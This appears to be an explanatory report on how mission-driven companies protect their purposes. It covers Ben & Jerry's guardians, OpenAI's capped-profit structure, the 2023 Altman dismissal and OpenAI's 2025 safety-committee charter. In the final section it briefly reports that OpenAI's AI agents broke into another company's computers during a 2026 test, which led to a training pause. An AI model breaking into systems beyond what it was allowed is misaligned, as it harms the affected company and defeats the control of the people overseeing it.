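Unilever had by then announced that it would spin off its ice cream brands. The new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, separated from Unilever in December 2025 and imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on the independent directors, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight board members were gone by January, leaving only the two with ties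 to the owner.

In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that, in Castel's view, the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments.

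Days later the company named three new independent directors and said it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added the directors improperly. The old foundation says it expects to close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding, which Magnum disputes. None of this has visibly hurt the business. Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, reports that sales have grown 9% for the year to date and that revenue is above $1bn.

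This case gives a rare view of what a company would have done without its mission, because the owner and the guardians looked at the same brand and the same licence in the same month and chose differently. The guardians' power clearly changed the first decision, but it is less clear whether their written objective did. Fried and Reiter argue that the text did not support them, because the historical mission concerned matters like sustainability, farming and philanthropy, and the articles of incorporation call it "nonpartisan". In its 2022 *Complaint in Ben & Jerry's Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc.*, the company described its core values as including human rights and dignity, which is broad enough to cover almost anything. The same text had been in force for twenty years without producing a boycott, while outside pressure and the people on the board had changed.

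### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter generalize from this case. They call the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer only to themselves. Critics of such arrangements usually expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but warn that guardians may also do too much.

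Fried and Reiter argue that a company can tie a manager's pay to profit but cannot reward the guardians of its mission for doing their job well, because there is no agreed measure of benefit to society. If investors cannot remove the guardians either, a guardian faces no discipline for misjudging what the mission requires or the extent of their power. Such a guardian may hurt investors and also set back the mission. They call this outcome "double trouble" and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

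They find only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days, which they also count as double trouble. Anthropic has had no such crisis, and a large enough majority of its shareholders can end the guardians' trust. They predict that few companies will choose irremovable guardians in future.

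Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration that grew out of the case. Regardless of that link, the thesis needs testing because it rests on only two companies, both of which failed. If irremovable guardians caused a disaster at only 22% of companies, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of two out of two failing. Fried and Reiter also formed the theory by looking at these failures, so the failures can't serve as an independent test of it. They acknowledge that guardians might work well for decades or indefinitely elsewhere.

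The harm to investors is real but hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10bn of its stock market value over a very short period, about thirty times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20bn to $26bn over the following months. However, Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement and warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its margins. A longer window takes in more unrelated news, so the larger figure is less reliable. By Gioino's account, the states' sales came to almost $1bn, less than 1% of Unilever's value of about $150bn at the time. When Jope announced his retirement in 2022, he had also recently failed in an unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business.

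The directors may have achieved the opposite of their mission, because Zinger, whose licence would have run out, ended up owning the business for good. If they wanted the ice cream out of the settlements, they failed completely. But Janglo's *Ben & Jerry's slams Unilever's new arrangement to sell ice cream in Israel* quotes the company's response to the sale, which was that it would "no longer profit" from Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Directors who mainly wanted to stop taking part therefore got some of what they wanted.

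If the board had kept quiet in 2021, the sales would have continued under the licence, and the board could still have refused a later renewal. It lost that option by acting, but Unilever would probably have overridden a later refusal too, which would make the option worth very little. It therefore seems fairer to say that the board's action was a very expensive failure than that it achieved the opposite of what the board wanted.

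*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead blames the owner, arguing that a mission-driven subsidiary is fatally vulnerable to a parent company that has other motives and that nobody can check. The argument has considerable merit. The independent directors could announce a boycott but could not carry one out, because Unilever controlled the chief executive, the staff and the website. Fried told Gioino that the directors "couldn't easily be removed", yet Magnum removed all of them within about two months by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of that move is still in dispute, and that for more than four years everybody, including Unilever, behaved as if the directors could not be removed.

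Both diagnoses fit the facts, but they lead to opposite remedies. Fried and Reiter would let investors dismiss the guardians, whereas the rival view would restrain the parent. The case better supports the narrower conclusion that two bodies with overlapping "primary" powers and no agreed way of settling disputes will eventually fight, and that the one with the staff and the money will probably win.

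### Danone, Etsy and Veeva

Most companies with a stakeholder mandate have no guardians to protect the mandate, and their shareholders elect the directors as usual. Three listed companies illustrate what tends to happen under this arrangement.

Shareholders of the French food company Danone voted in June 2020 to make it an *entreprise à mission*, with about 99% of the votes cast in favour. This status, which France created in 2019, requires a company to write a purpose and social objectives into its articles, set up a committee to monitor them and have an outside body check its progress. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with shareholder primacy.

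Five months later Danone announced a reorganisation that would cut up to 2,000 jobs. Its shares had done worse than those of rivals such as Nestlé. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, pressed for a change of leadership, and in March 2021 the board removed Faber. The investors objected to weak returns and to the concentration of power in one man, and Danone kept its mission status after he left. His removal therefore does not prove, as people often claim, that investors will not tolerate a mission. It does show that being the mission's main champion did not protect Faber, and that the mission did not stop the company from cutting jobs when profits were under pressure.

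Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, never took on the legal duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC). It was certified as a "B Corp" by B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social performance and requires Delaware companies to become PBCs to keep the certificate. In 2017, after a hedge fund criticised Etsy's spending, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its workforce over the year. Etsy then announced that it would not become a PBC and would give up the certificate. The law at that time required a two-thirds shareholder vote for the change, which was a real obstacle, but the new managers had just been brought in to raise profits and had little reason to attempt it.

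In 2021 Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC). About 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Its stated public benefit is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. A software company would try to make its customers more productive under any charter, so the clause rarely conflicts with profit. Shareholders may have supported the conversion so readily because they didn't expect it to reduce their returns.

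### What directors do with permission

Researchers can study many boards at once by looking at company sales. In the 1980s more than thirty US states responded to a wave of hostile takeovers by passing "constituency statutes", which allow directors to consider employees, communities and others when deciding whether to sell. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines the terms directors negotiated in more than a hundred sales of public companies to private equity firms under these laws over two decades.

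Private equity buyers often borrow heavily and cut costs, so employees had reason to worry. The directors obtained high prices for shareholders, and frequently payments or continuing jobs for executives and themselves, but almost nothing for anyone else. Where an agreement did mention employees or a local community, the promise was usually vague or unenforceable by anyone outside the deal. The three researchers later examined more than a hundred acquisitions worth over $1bn each from the first two years of the pandemic and found much the same, although many chief executives were publicly promising to look after stakeholders at the time.

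These results are the most direct evidence in this section on the effect of the written objective, because the statutes changed what directors could consider without changing their pay or who elected them. Bebchuk and Tallarita had already explained why they expected little effect in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). Investors elect directors, and directors' pay often rises with the share price, so permission to help others gives directors no reason to do so. They also examined the 2019 statement in which 181 chief executives of large US companies committed themselves to all their stakeholders. They asked the companies who had approved it, and 47 of the 48 that answered said the board had not. Bebchuk and Tallarita took this as a sign that the signatories expected no major change in how they ran their businesses.

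One reply from their critics, *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Savitt and Kovvali, 2021), defends leaving directors the discretion to take stakeholders seriously. In another reply the same year, the Oxford economist Colin Mayer argued that the choice between shareholders and stakeholders is a false one, and that companies should commit themselves to a purpose of solving problems profitably without profiting from causing them. In his view, evidence that duties fail when they are optional is not an argument against making them binding.

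The sample also contains only companies that were sold, so it leaves out any board that turned a buyer away for the sake of its workers. Refusing to sell may be the most useful thing a constituency statute allows. Sales are unusual, too, because the directors are about to leave and will no longer need the staff's goodwill. They might treat employees better in an ordinary year. These objections limit what the study can prove about everyday management, but they do less to explain why boards that had decided to sell, and had a hundred chances to ask for a limit on layoffs, hardly ever got one.

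A PBC's duty to balance is formally stronger than a constituency statute, so its directors might behave differently. There is little research on this. Haskell Murray, a law professor, checked in 2015 whether benefit corporations in some of the first states to allow them had published the reports the law required, and fewer than one in ten had. Most were small private companies under little outside scrutiny, which may excuse them a little, but writing a report is much easier than giving up a profitable product.

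Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, counted about $2.5bn of venture capital investment in nearly 300 public benefit corporations (PBCs) between 2013 and 2019. Venture capitalists look for very high returns, so their willingness to invest suggests that they do not expect the form to reduce those returns much. Fisch and Solomon, in a 2021 chapter on the value of the PBC, likewise doubt that the form can stop directors from maximising shareholder value. To settle the matter, a study would have to follow PBCs and matched ordinary companies through decisions in which the public benefit cost money, and none of these studies does.

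### What owners and pay can do

Foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and lasted longer than others. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60% of them survive for forty years, against about 10% of other companies. Børsting and Thomsen also found that foundation-owned companies pay employees better and keep them longer.

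Some of the gap in survival probably existed before the foundations did. Founders leave companies to foundations when the companies are already successful, so a fair comparison would be with other successful companies of the same age. The research also concerns ownership rather than a written objective. Fried and Reiter note that three of the four aims of Novo Nordisk's foundation, such as supporting medical research, depend on a steady flow of money from the company. The fourth is to give the company a stable base. Such a foundation wants profit for a very long time, which makes it a patient shareholder but gives it little reason to hold back a lucrative product.

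Fried and Reiter put the American chocolate maker Hershey in the same group, because the charitable trust that controls it needs income for a school. But one decision at Hershey favoured outsiders at far greater expense than any at Ben & Jerry's. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell the company, and its shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it would harm the local community, and the trustees gave up. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7bn of shareholder wealth. The trustees were in charge of the mission but had wanted to sell, and the town kept its company because a state official had the power to intervene and votes to gain by using it.

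Executive pay is easier to change than ownership, and there is better causal evidence about its effects. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied about 800 shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2012 that sought to tie executives' pay to long-term results. They compared companies where such a proposal narrowly passed with those where one narrowly failed. Companies where 50.5% voted in favour should on average resemble those where 49.5% did, so a later difference between the two groups probably comes from passing the proposal.

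Companies where the proposal for longer-term executive pay passed invested more in innovation and in relations with stakeholders such as employees. Their stock market value rose, and in time so did their operating profits. The change in pay produced these effects without any change to the companies' charters. Since shareholders gained, the extra spending on stakeholders was an investment rather than a sacrifice. Longer-term pay might therefore persuade executives to fund safety work that protects the company's own future, but the result gives no reason to think they would fund safety work if they didn't expect the company to recover the money.

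## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board could choose and dismiss the chief executive, a power the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lacked. The board also controlled a for-profit company whose investors had accepted a limit on their returns and agreed in writing that the mission came before their financial interests. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

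### A nonprofit that needed billions

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that as a nonprofit it aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Its backers committed $1bn, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors for neglecting profit, and very few people could sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting its mission. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, that right normally belongs to the directors and the state's attorney general, not to donors.

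In 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The Charter says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In it, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

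Keeping this promise would be a huge sacrifice for OpenAI, which would have to stop competing just as AGI came within reach. But OpenAI reserved the right to judge whether a rival was close enough, safe enough and well-meaning enough to qualify, and no rival could compel it to act. The promise may also have lapsed. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, sets out five principles for OpenAI's work and does not repeat it. He writes instead that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

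By 2019 OpenAI had decided that donations would not pay for the computers it needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist until 2024, later told a court that large funding made the difference between "an ant and a cat". OpenAI therefore set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could hold stakes (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

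The operating agreement that Frazier quotes ranked the mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter above profit. This made principles published on a web page a term of a contract. However, the other parties to the contract were investors and employees, who would lose money if anyone enforced that term.

### What a profit cap can and cannot do

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10m could receive at most $1bn. If the stake would otherwise have paid $5bn, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $4bn. If it would have paid $400m, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would receive nothing from the cap.

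OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it wanted to avoid an incentive to "capture value without bound" and so risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Whether a cap removes that incentive depends on how much a cautious company would earn. Suppose the $10m investor can press for a careful release, which pays a guaranteed sum, or a rushed one. The rushed release has an 80% chance of paying more and a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves the investor with nothing.

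| Careful release pays, before any cap | Rushed release pays if it works, before any cap | Investor without a cap prefers | Investor capped at $1bn prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600m | $900m | Rushed ($720m on average) | Rushed ($720m on average) |
| $600m | $5bn | Rushed ($4bn on average) | Rushed ($800m on average) |
| $2bn | $5bn | Rushed ($4bn on average) | Careful ($1bn, against $800m on average) |

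In the top row nobody comes near the cap, so it does nothing. In the middle row the cap takes $4bn from a lucky investor, yet the investor still prefers to rush, because the careful release pays so much less than the cap. Only in the bottom row does the cap change the investor's preference. The careful release already earns the full $1bn, and the gamble can only lose some of it. In general, the cap changes the choice when

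p × K < S < p × W

where p is the chance that the rushed release works, K the cap, S what the careful release would pay without a cap, and W what the rushed one would pay if it worked, with W larger than K. Here that means careful payoffs between $800m and $4bn. A cap is therefore a safeguard for a company that is already winning. It does little for one that is behind, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

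The cap also limits the total return but not how quickly it arrives. An investor who discounts future returns at 10% a year and expects the full $1bn loses about $91m if it comes a year late, so even an investor certain of reaching the cap has a reason to oppose a delay. Any return above the cap goes to the nonprofit, whose directors could not keep it for themselves but might have good uses for another $4bn.

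The 100-times figure attracted ridicule, and TechCrunch reported a concern that the structure was "limited" in name only. But that figure applied only to the first round. Microsoft, which became the largest investor, was not part of that round, according to Fortune (2019), and OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects public statements on the subject, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". At six times, for example, an investor who put in $10m would reach the limit at $60m, so the cap could affect decisions much sooner than at 100 times.

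The same post cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Four rises would roughly double a $1bn cap, and the careful release would then have to pay about $1.7bn, rather than $800m, before the cap made any difference. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring. The company was still losing money in 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), so the nonprofit probably never received any money because of the cap.

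### Why the board dismissed Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. They said in a short statement, which Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reproduces, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this hindered its ability to do its job.

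For more than two years the public knew little else. The best evidence came in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland and most of the people involved testified under oath. Sutskever said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document about what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", and he confirmed that Altman had set executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7bn at the time of the trial. This gave him a strong financial reason to protect the company's reputation, which makes his testimony more credible than most.

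Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, report that this did not surprise her, since she was used to the board knowing little, and that she concluded Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. She said a pattern of behaviour, rather than any one act, had led to the dismissal. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

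Altman denied trying to deceive anybody. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal.

The role of safety in the dismissal is less clear. In the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale, a law firm the company hired to review the affair, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. The firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) quotes its findings that the board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

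The testimony also links the dismissal to safety, though indirectly. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that evaluates risky releases (Particle News, *Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman misled her on safety review*). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get "a lot higher". *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also describes a dispute over Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. By this account, Altman misled another director by claiming McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

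These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding if the board was not trying to stop a particular product. Directors who meet occasionally and cannot inspect the models themselves depend on the chief executive to tell them what is dangerous. The board seems to have acted to protect its ability to make safety decisions, before it faced any specific one. That was reasonable for a board responsible for guarding a mission, but it left the directors with no dangerous model to cite when people asked why they had dismissed Altman.

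### Five days in November

The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman; he resigned within hours. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. By Saturday, there were reports that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch.

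On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everybody. Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, also signed.

The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but no merger followed. Sutskever, who confirmed the talks at the trial, said he was "not excited" by the idea. Merging with a safety-minded rival would have resembled the OpenAI Charter's promise to assist such a project if it came close to building AGI first, but the directors were trying to resolve a crisis, and there is no sign that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

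Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, but Altman rejoined in March 2024.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI broke up two of its safety teams, including hers, and she left. Piedmont Exedra reports that she thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without the teams' work. The change of directors may have contributed to the breakup, but Campbell also described a longer shift from research to commercial products, which the old board had not stopped.

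### How Musk v. Altman ended

Musk had given OpenAI $38m in its early years and owned a rival AI developer by the time he sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had funded by turning it into a business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150bn to the nonprofit, and he wanted both men removed from their posts.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury found that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

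The jurors never reached the merits, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether the 2023 board had been right about Altman. The only person with the money and determination to test OpenAI's obligations before a jury was a competitor who sued late, which suggests that a nonprofit's mission is hard to enforce from outside.

### The amoral drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers the most developed explanation of why the board lost. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase "amoral drift" in 2017 to describe how listed companies abandon their principles. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, intending to make it dirty and more profitable. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but sells because a few shares will not decide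 the outcome. Directors who want to keep control expect this and make the company dirty themselves.

OpenAI had no scattered shareholders and had given its investors no say over the board, but according to the chapter, it had guarded against the wrong people. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power. It cannot pay for them in cash alone, so it pays partly in claims on future profit. The researchers and the computing supplier then want what shareholders want, but unlike shareholders, they can stop the company working by walking out or switching off the servers. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". When the board acted against their interests, it had to give way or let OpenAI collapse.

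OpenAI's employees had considerable money at stake. They had had few chances to sell their shares, and a sale was planned when Altman was dismissed. While he was gone, investors were withdrawing from purchases of employees' shares and considering marking their own stakes down to zero. The sale closed in February 2024, with the investment firm Thrive Capital as the buyer. It valued OpenAI at $80bn, about 2.8 times the $29bn valuation at the previous sale a year earlier.

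Microsoft had invested $13bn in OpenAI, apparently much of it in computing credits, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. Jurors saw texts in which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed new directors for OpenAI. During the crisis, Nadella had told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Zilis took this to mean complete control, but Nadella testified that he had been talking about technology.

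The employees and Microsoft had the power to win and a financial reason to use it, but this does not show that the employees signed the letter because of money. The letter accused the board of lacking competence and undermining the mission, though employees worried about their shares were unlikely to say so in it. Some presumably liked Altman, feared for their jobs, or signed because their colleagues had. The chapter describes its account of the board's defeat as partly speculation.

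### The case that the board blundered

On a less structural reading, the directors had a defensible case and presented it badly. They had 52 pages of evidence but published only a few sentences. They gave Microsoft no warning, and Nadella got no clear answers when he asked for specifics. He told the court it was "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). WilmerHale found that the board had not expected its decision to destabilise the company.

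The board also chose two interim chief executives in three days, and neither supported the board. Murati campaigned for Altman's return. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board might have kept enough people to survive if it had lined up a willing successor, given the staff its reasons and spoken to its main supplier beforehand.

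Murati and Sutskever are the best test of this reading because they had supplied much of the case against Altman and still ended up wanting him back. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process. She also said the problems with Altman continued after he returned. She had not changed her mind about him, but she thought the company would not survive unless he came back.

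Even the board's own witnesses gave in once the mass departure looked real, which favours the amoral drift argument. But it looked real because almost everyone else had signed after seeing only the board's short statement. If the board had explained itself properly, perhaps 400 would have signed instead of 670, and Murati and Sutskever might have held firm. It seems most likely that the shares and the Microsoft offer made a revolt possible, and that the board's silence made it nearly unanimous.

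The two readings imply different remedies. Better preparation costs almost nothing. The chapter makes more ambitious proposals, such as awarding employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, as judged by an outside body. According to the chapter, such awards usually pay out after about three years, while the worst harms from AI might take decades to appear. It also considers having the company sell special low-cost bonds to investors who care about its mission, so that it could pay staff in cash, but concludes that enough investors are unlikely to buy them. Fried and Reiter would take the opposite approach and let investors remove the guardians.

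### Employees are stakeholders too

About 96% of OpenAI's workers wanted Altman back, and so did Microsoft, the company's largest business partner. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was reassuring customers that their service would continue. This differs from the conflict that advocates of stakeholder mandates usually imagine, with shareholders on one side and everyone else, especially workers in need of protection, on the other. A director who simply tried to serve OpenAI's workers, business partner and customers would have reinstated Altman on the first day. The public, for whose benefit the board existed, had no part in the negotiations.

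Employees had signed documents accepting that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake, so the directors were entitled to ignore the share sale. But the employees said they were defending the mission too. A director devoted entirely to humanity could have chosen either to hold out or to give in. Holding out might have sent most of OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft, which had made no promise to put humanity before profit, while giving in would have left them working under a chief executive the board did not believe.

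Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on AI and corporate law, observes that structures like OpenAI's give directors more freedom to choose but "no direction". OpenAI's directors at least had a text that ranked the mission above everyone's financial interests. The directors of a public benefit corporation have no such ranking when what its employees want conflicts with what the public needs.

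## OpenAI since 2025: the safety duty in its charter and the 2026 training pause

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The old operating agreement had ranked the mission above profit in general. The new charter does so only for decisions about safety and security, in which directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests. Nine months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, and OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's managers gave several reasons for the pause but did not cite the charter, although the pause looks like the kind of decision the clause is meant to produce, since it was expensive and the public stood to benefit.

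### The bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI had to satisfy two state attorneys general over its restructuring because it began as a charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in that state. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI at first proposed a structure that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings opened a review in October 2024. After she and Bonta pressed the company, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Both then agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for a list of commitments.

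The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest version of the list. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give the Attorney General's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a new mission or a change of control.

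The restructuring removed the profit cap, so investors and the Foundation now own shares with no limit on their return. OpenAI said at the time that the Foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, values the Foundation's stake at close to $200bn.

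Under the cap, the Foundation would have received the excess only after investors reached their limits. Now it gains from every rise in the company's value, which gives it far more to spend on its mission but also a reason to oppose expensive delays. If a long delay cut the company's value by 2%, the Foundation's stake would lose $4bn in value, several times the $1bn or more that it plans to spend in a year.

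On safety and security issues, the PBC's charter requires its board to consider only the mission, and forbids it to consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee the right to approve its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the PBC's.

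### What the clause changes

Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, including Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company. OpenAI's structure is unusual because it gives identifiable people the power to act on the company's mission, and it goes well beyond what Delaware law requires of a PBC.

| | Ordinary Delaware PBC | OpenAI Group PBC |
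|---|---|---|
| What directors weigh when safety is at issue | Shareholders' money, affected people and a public benefit, in any proportion | The mission only |
| Who elects the directors | Shareholders | The Foundation |
| Who can stop an unsafe release | The company's board and managers | Also the SSC |
| Who can go to court | Shareholders above a threshold | Also California's attorney general, under the memorandum |
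| Progress reports | At least every two years, to shareholders | At least every year, to the public |

In the earlier hypothetical, a three-month delay costs shareholders $3bn and spares the public an expected $10bn of harm. Directors with an ordinary duty to balance these interests may count the public harm at one tenth of its value, or $1bn, and release the model. Under OpenAI's clause, directors would give the shareholders' $3bn loss no weight.

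The public may also lose something by waiting, however. If directors expect the model to bring its users and medical research $60bn a year in benefits, three months without it costs $15bn, and a director who thinks only of humanity releases it. The condition for delay is now

Δp × H > B

where Δp is the cut in the probability of disaster, H the harm to the public and B the benefit the public forgoes in the meantime. The clause takes investors out of the sum, but an optimistic board can obey it to the letter and still move fast.

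An OpenAI director might also argue that revenue serves the mission, because a company that runs short of it will leave the most powerful AI to somebody less careful. This reverses the reasoning that Delaware judges accept from ordinary directors, who may consider the interests of non-shareholders for the sake of shareholder value. The words "or any other interest" may rule out the OpenAI director's argument, but no court has yet interpreted them.

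The wording of the mission therefore matters. Jennings's office describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution" of the technology. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI quietly dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain finds no change to the mission since the restructuring. Both can be right, because the memorandum fixed the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's certificate when the deal closed. A director who must consider only whether AGI "benefits all of humanity" has somewhat more room to favour speed than one whose instructions also include the word "safely".

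### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the PBC, but largely the same people run both. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The others had to consider revenue as PBC directors and then decide, as Foundation directors, whether to overrule their own decisions. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training on the duties owed to each board.

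The memorandum also required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the appointment as a public relations move made amid an uproar over safety. The timing does suggest that, but anyone who stayed off the PBC's board would have met the requirement, and OpenAI chose someone who can judge technical claims about risk for himself. However, Christiano and Kolter are still only two of eleven directors.

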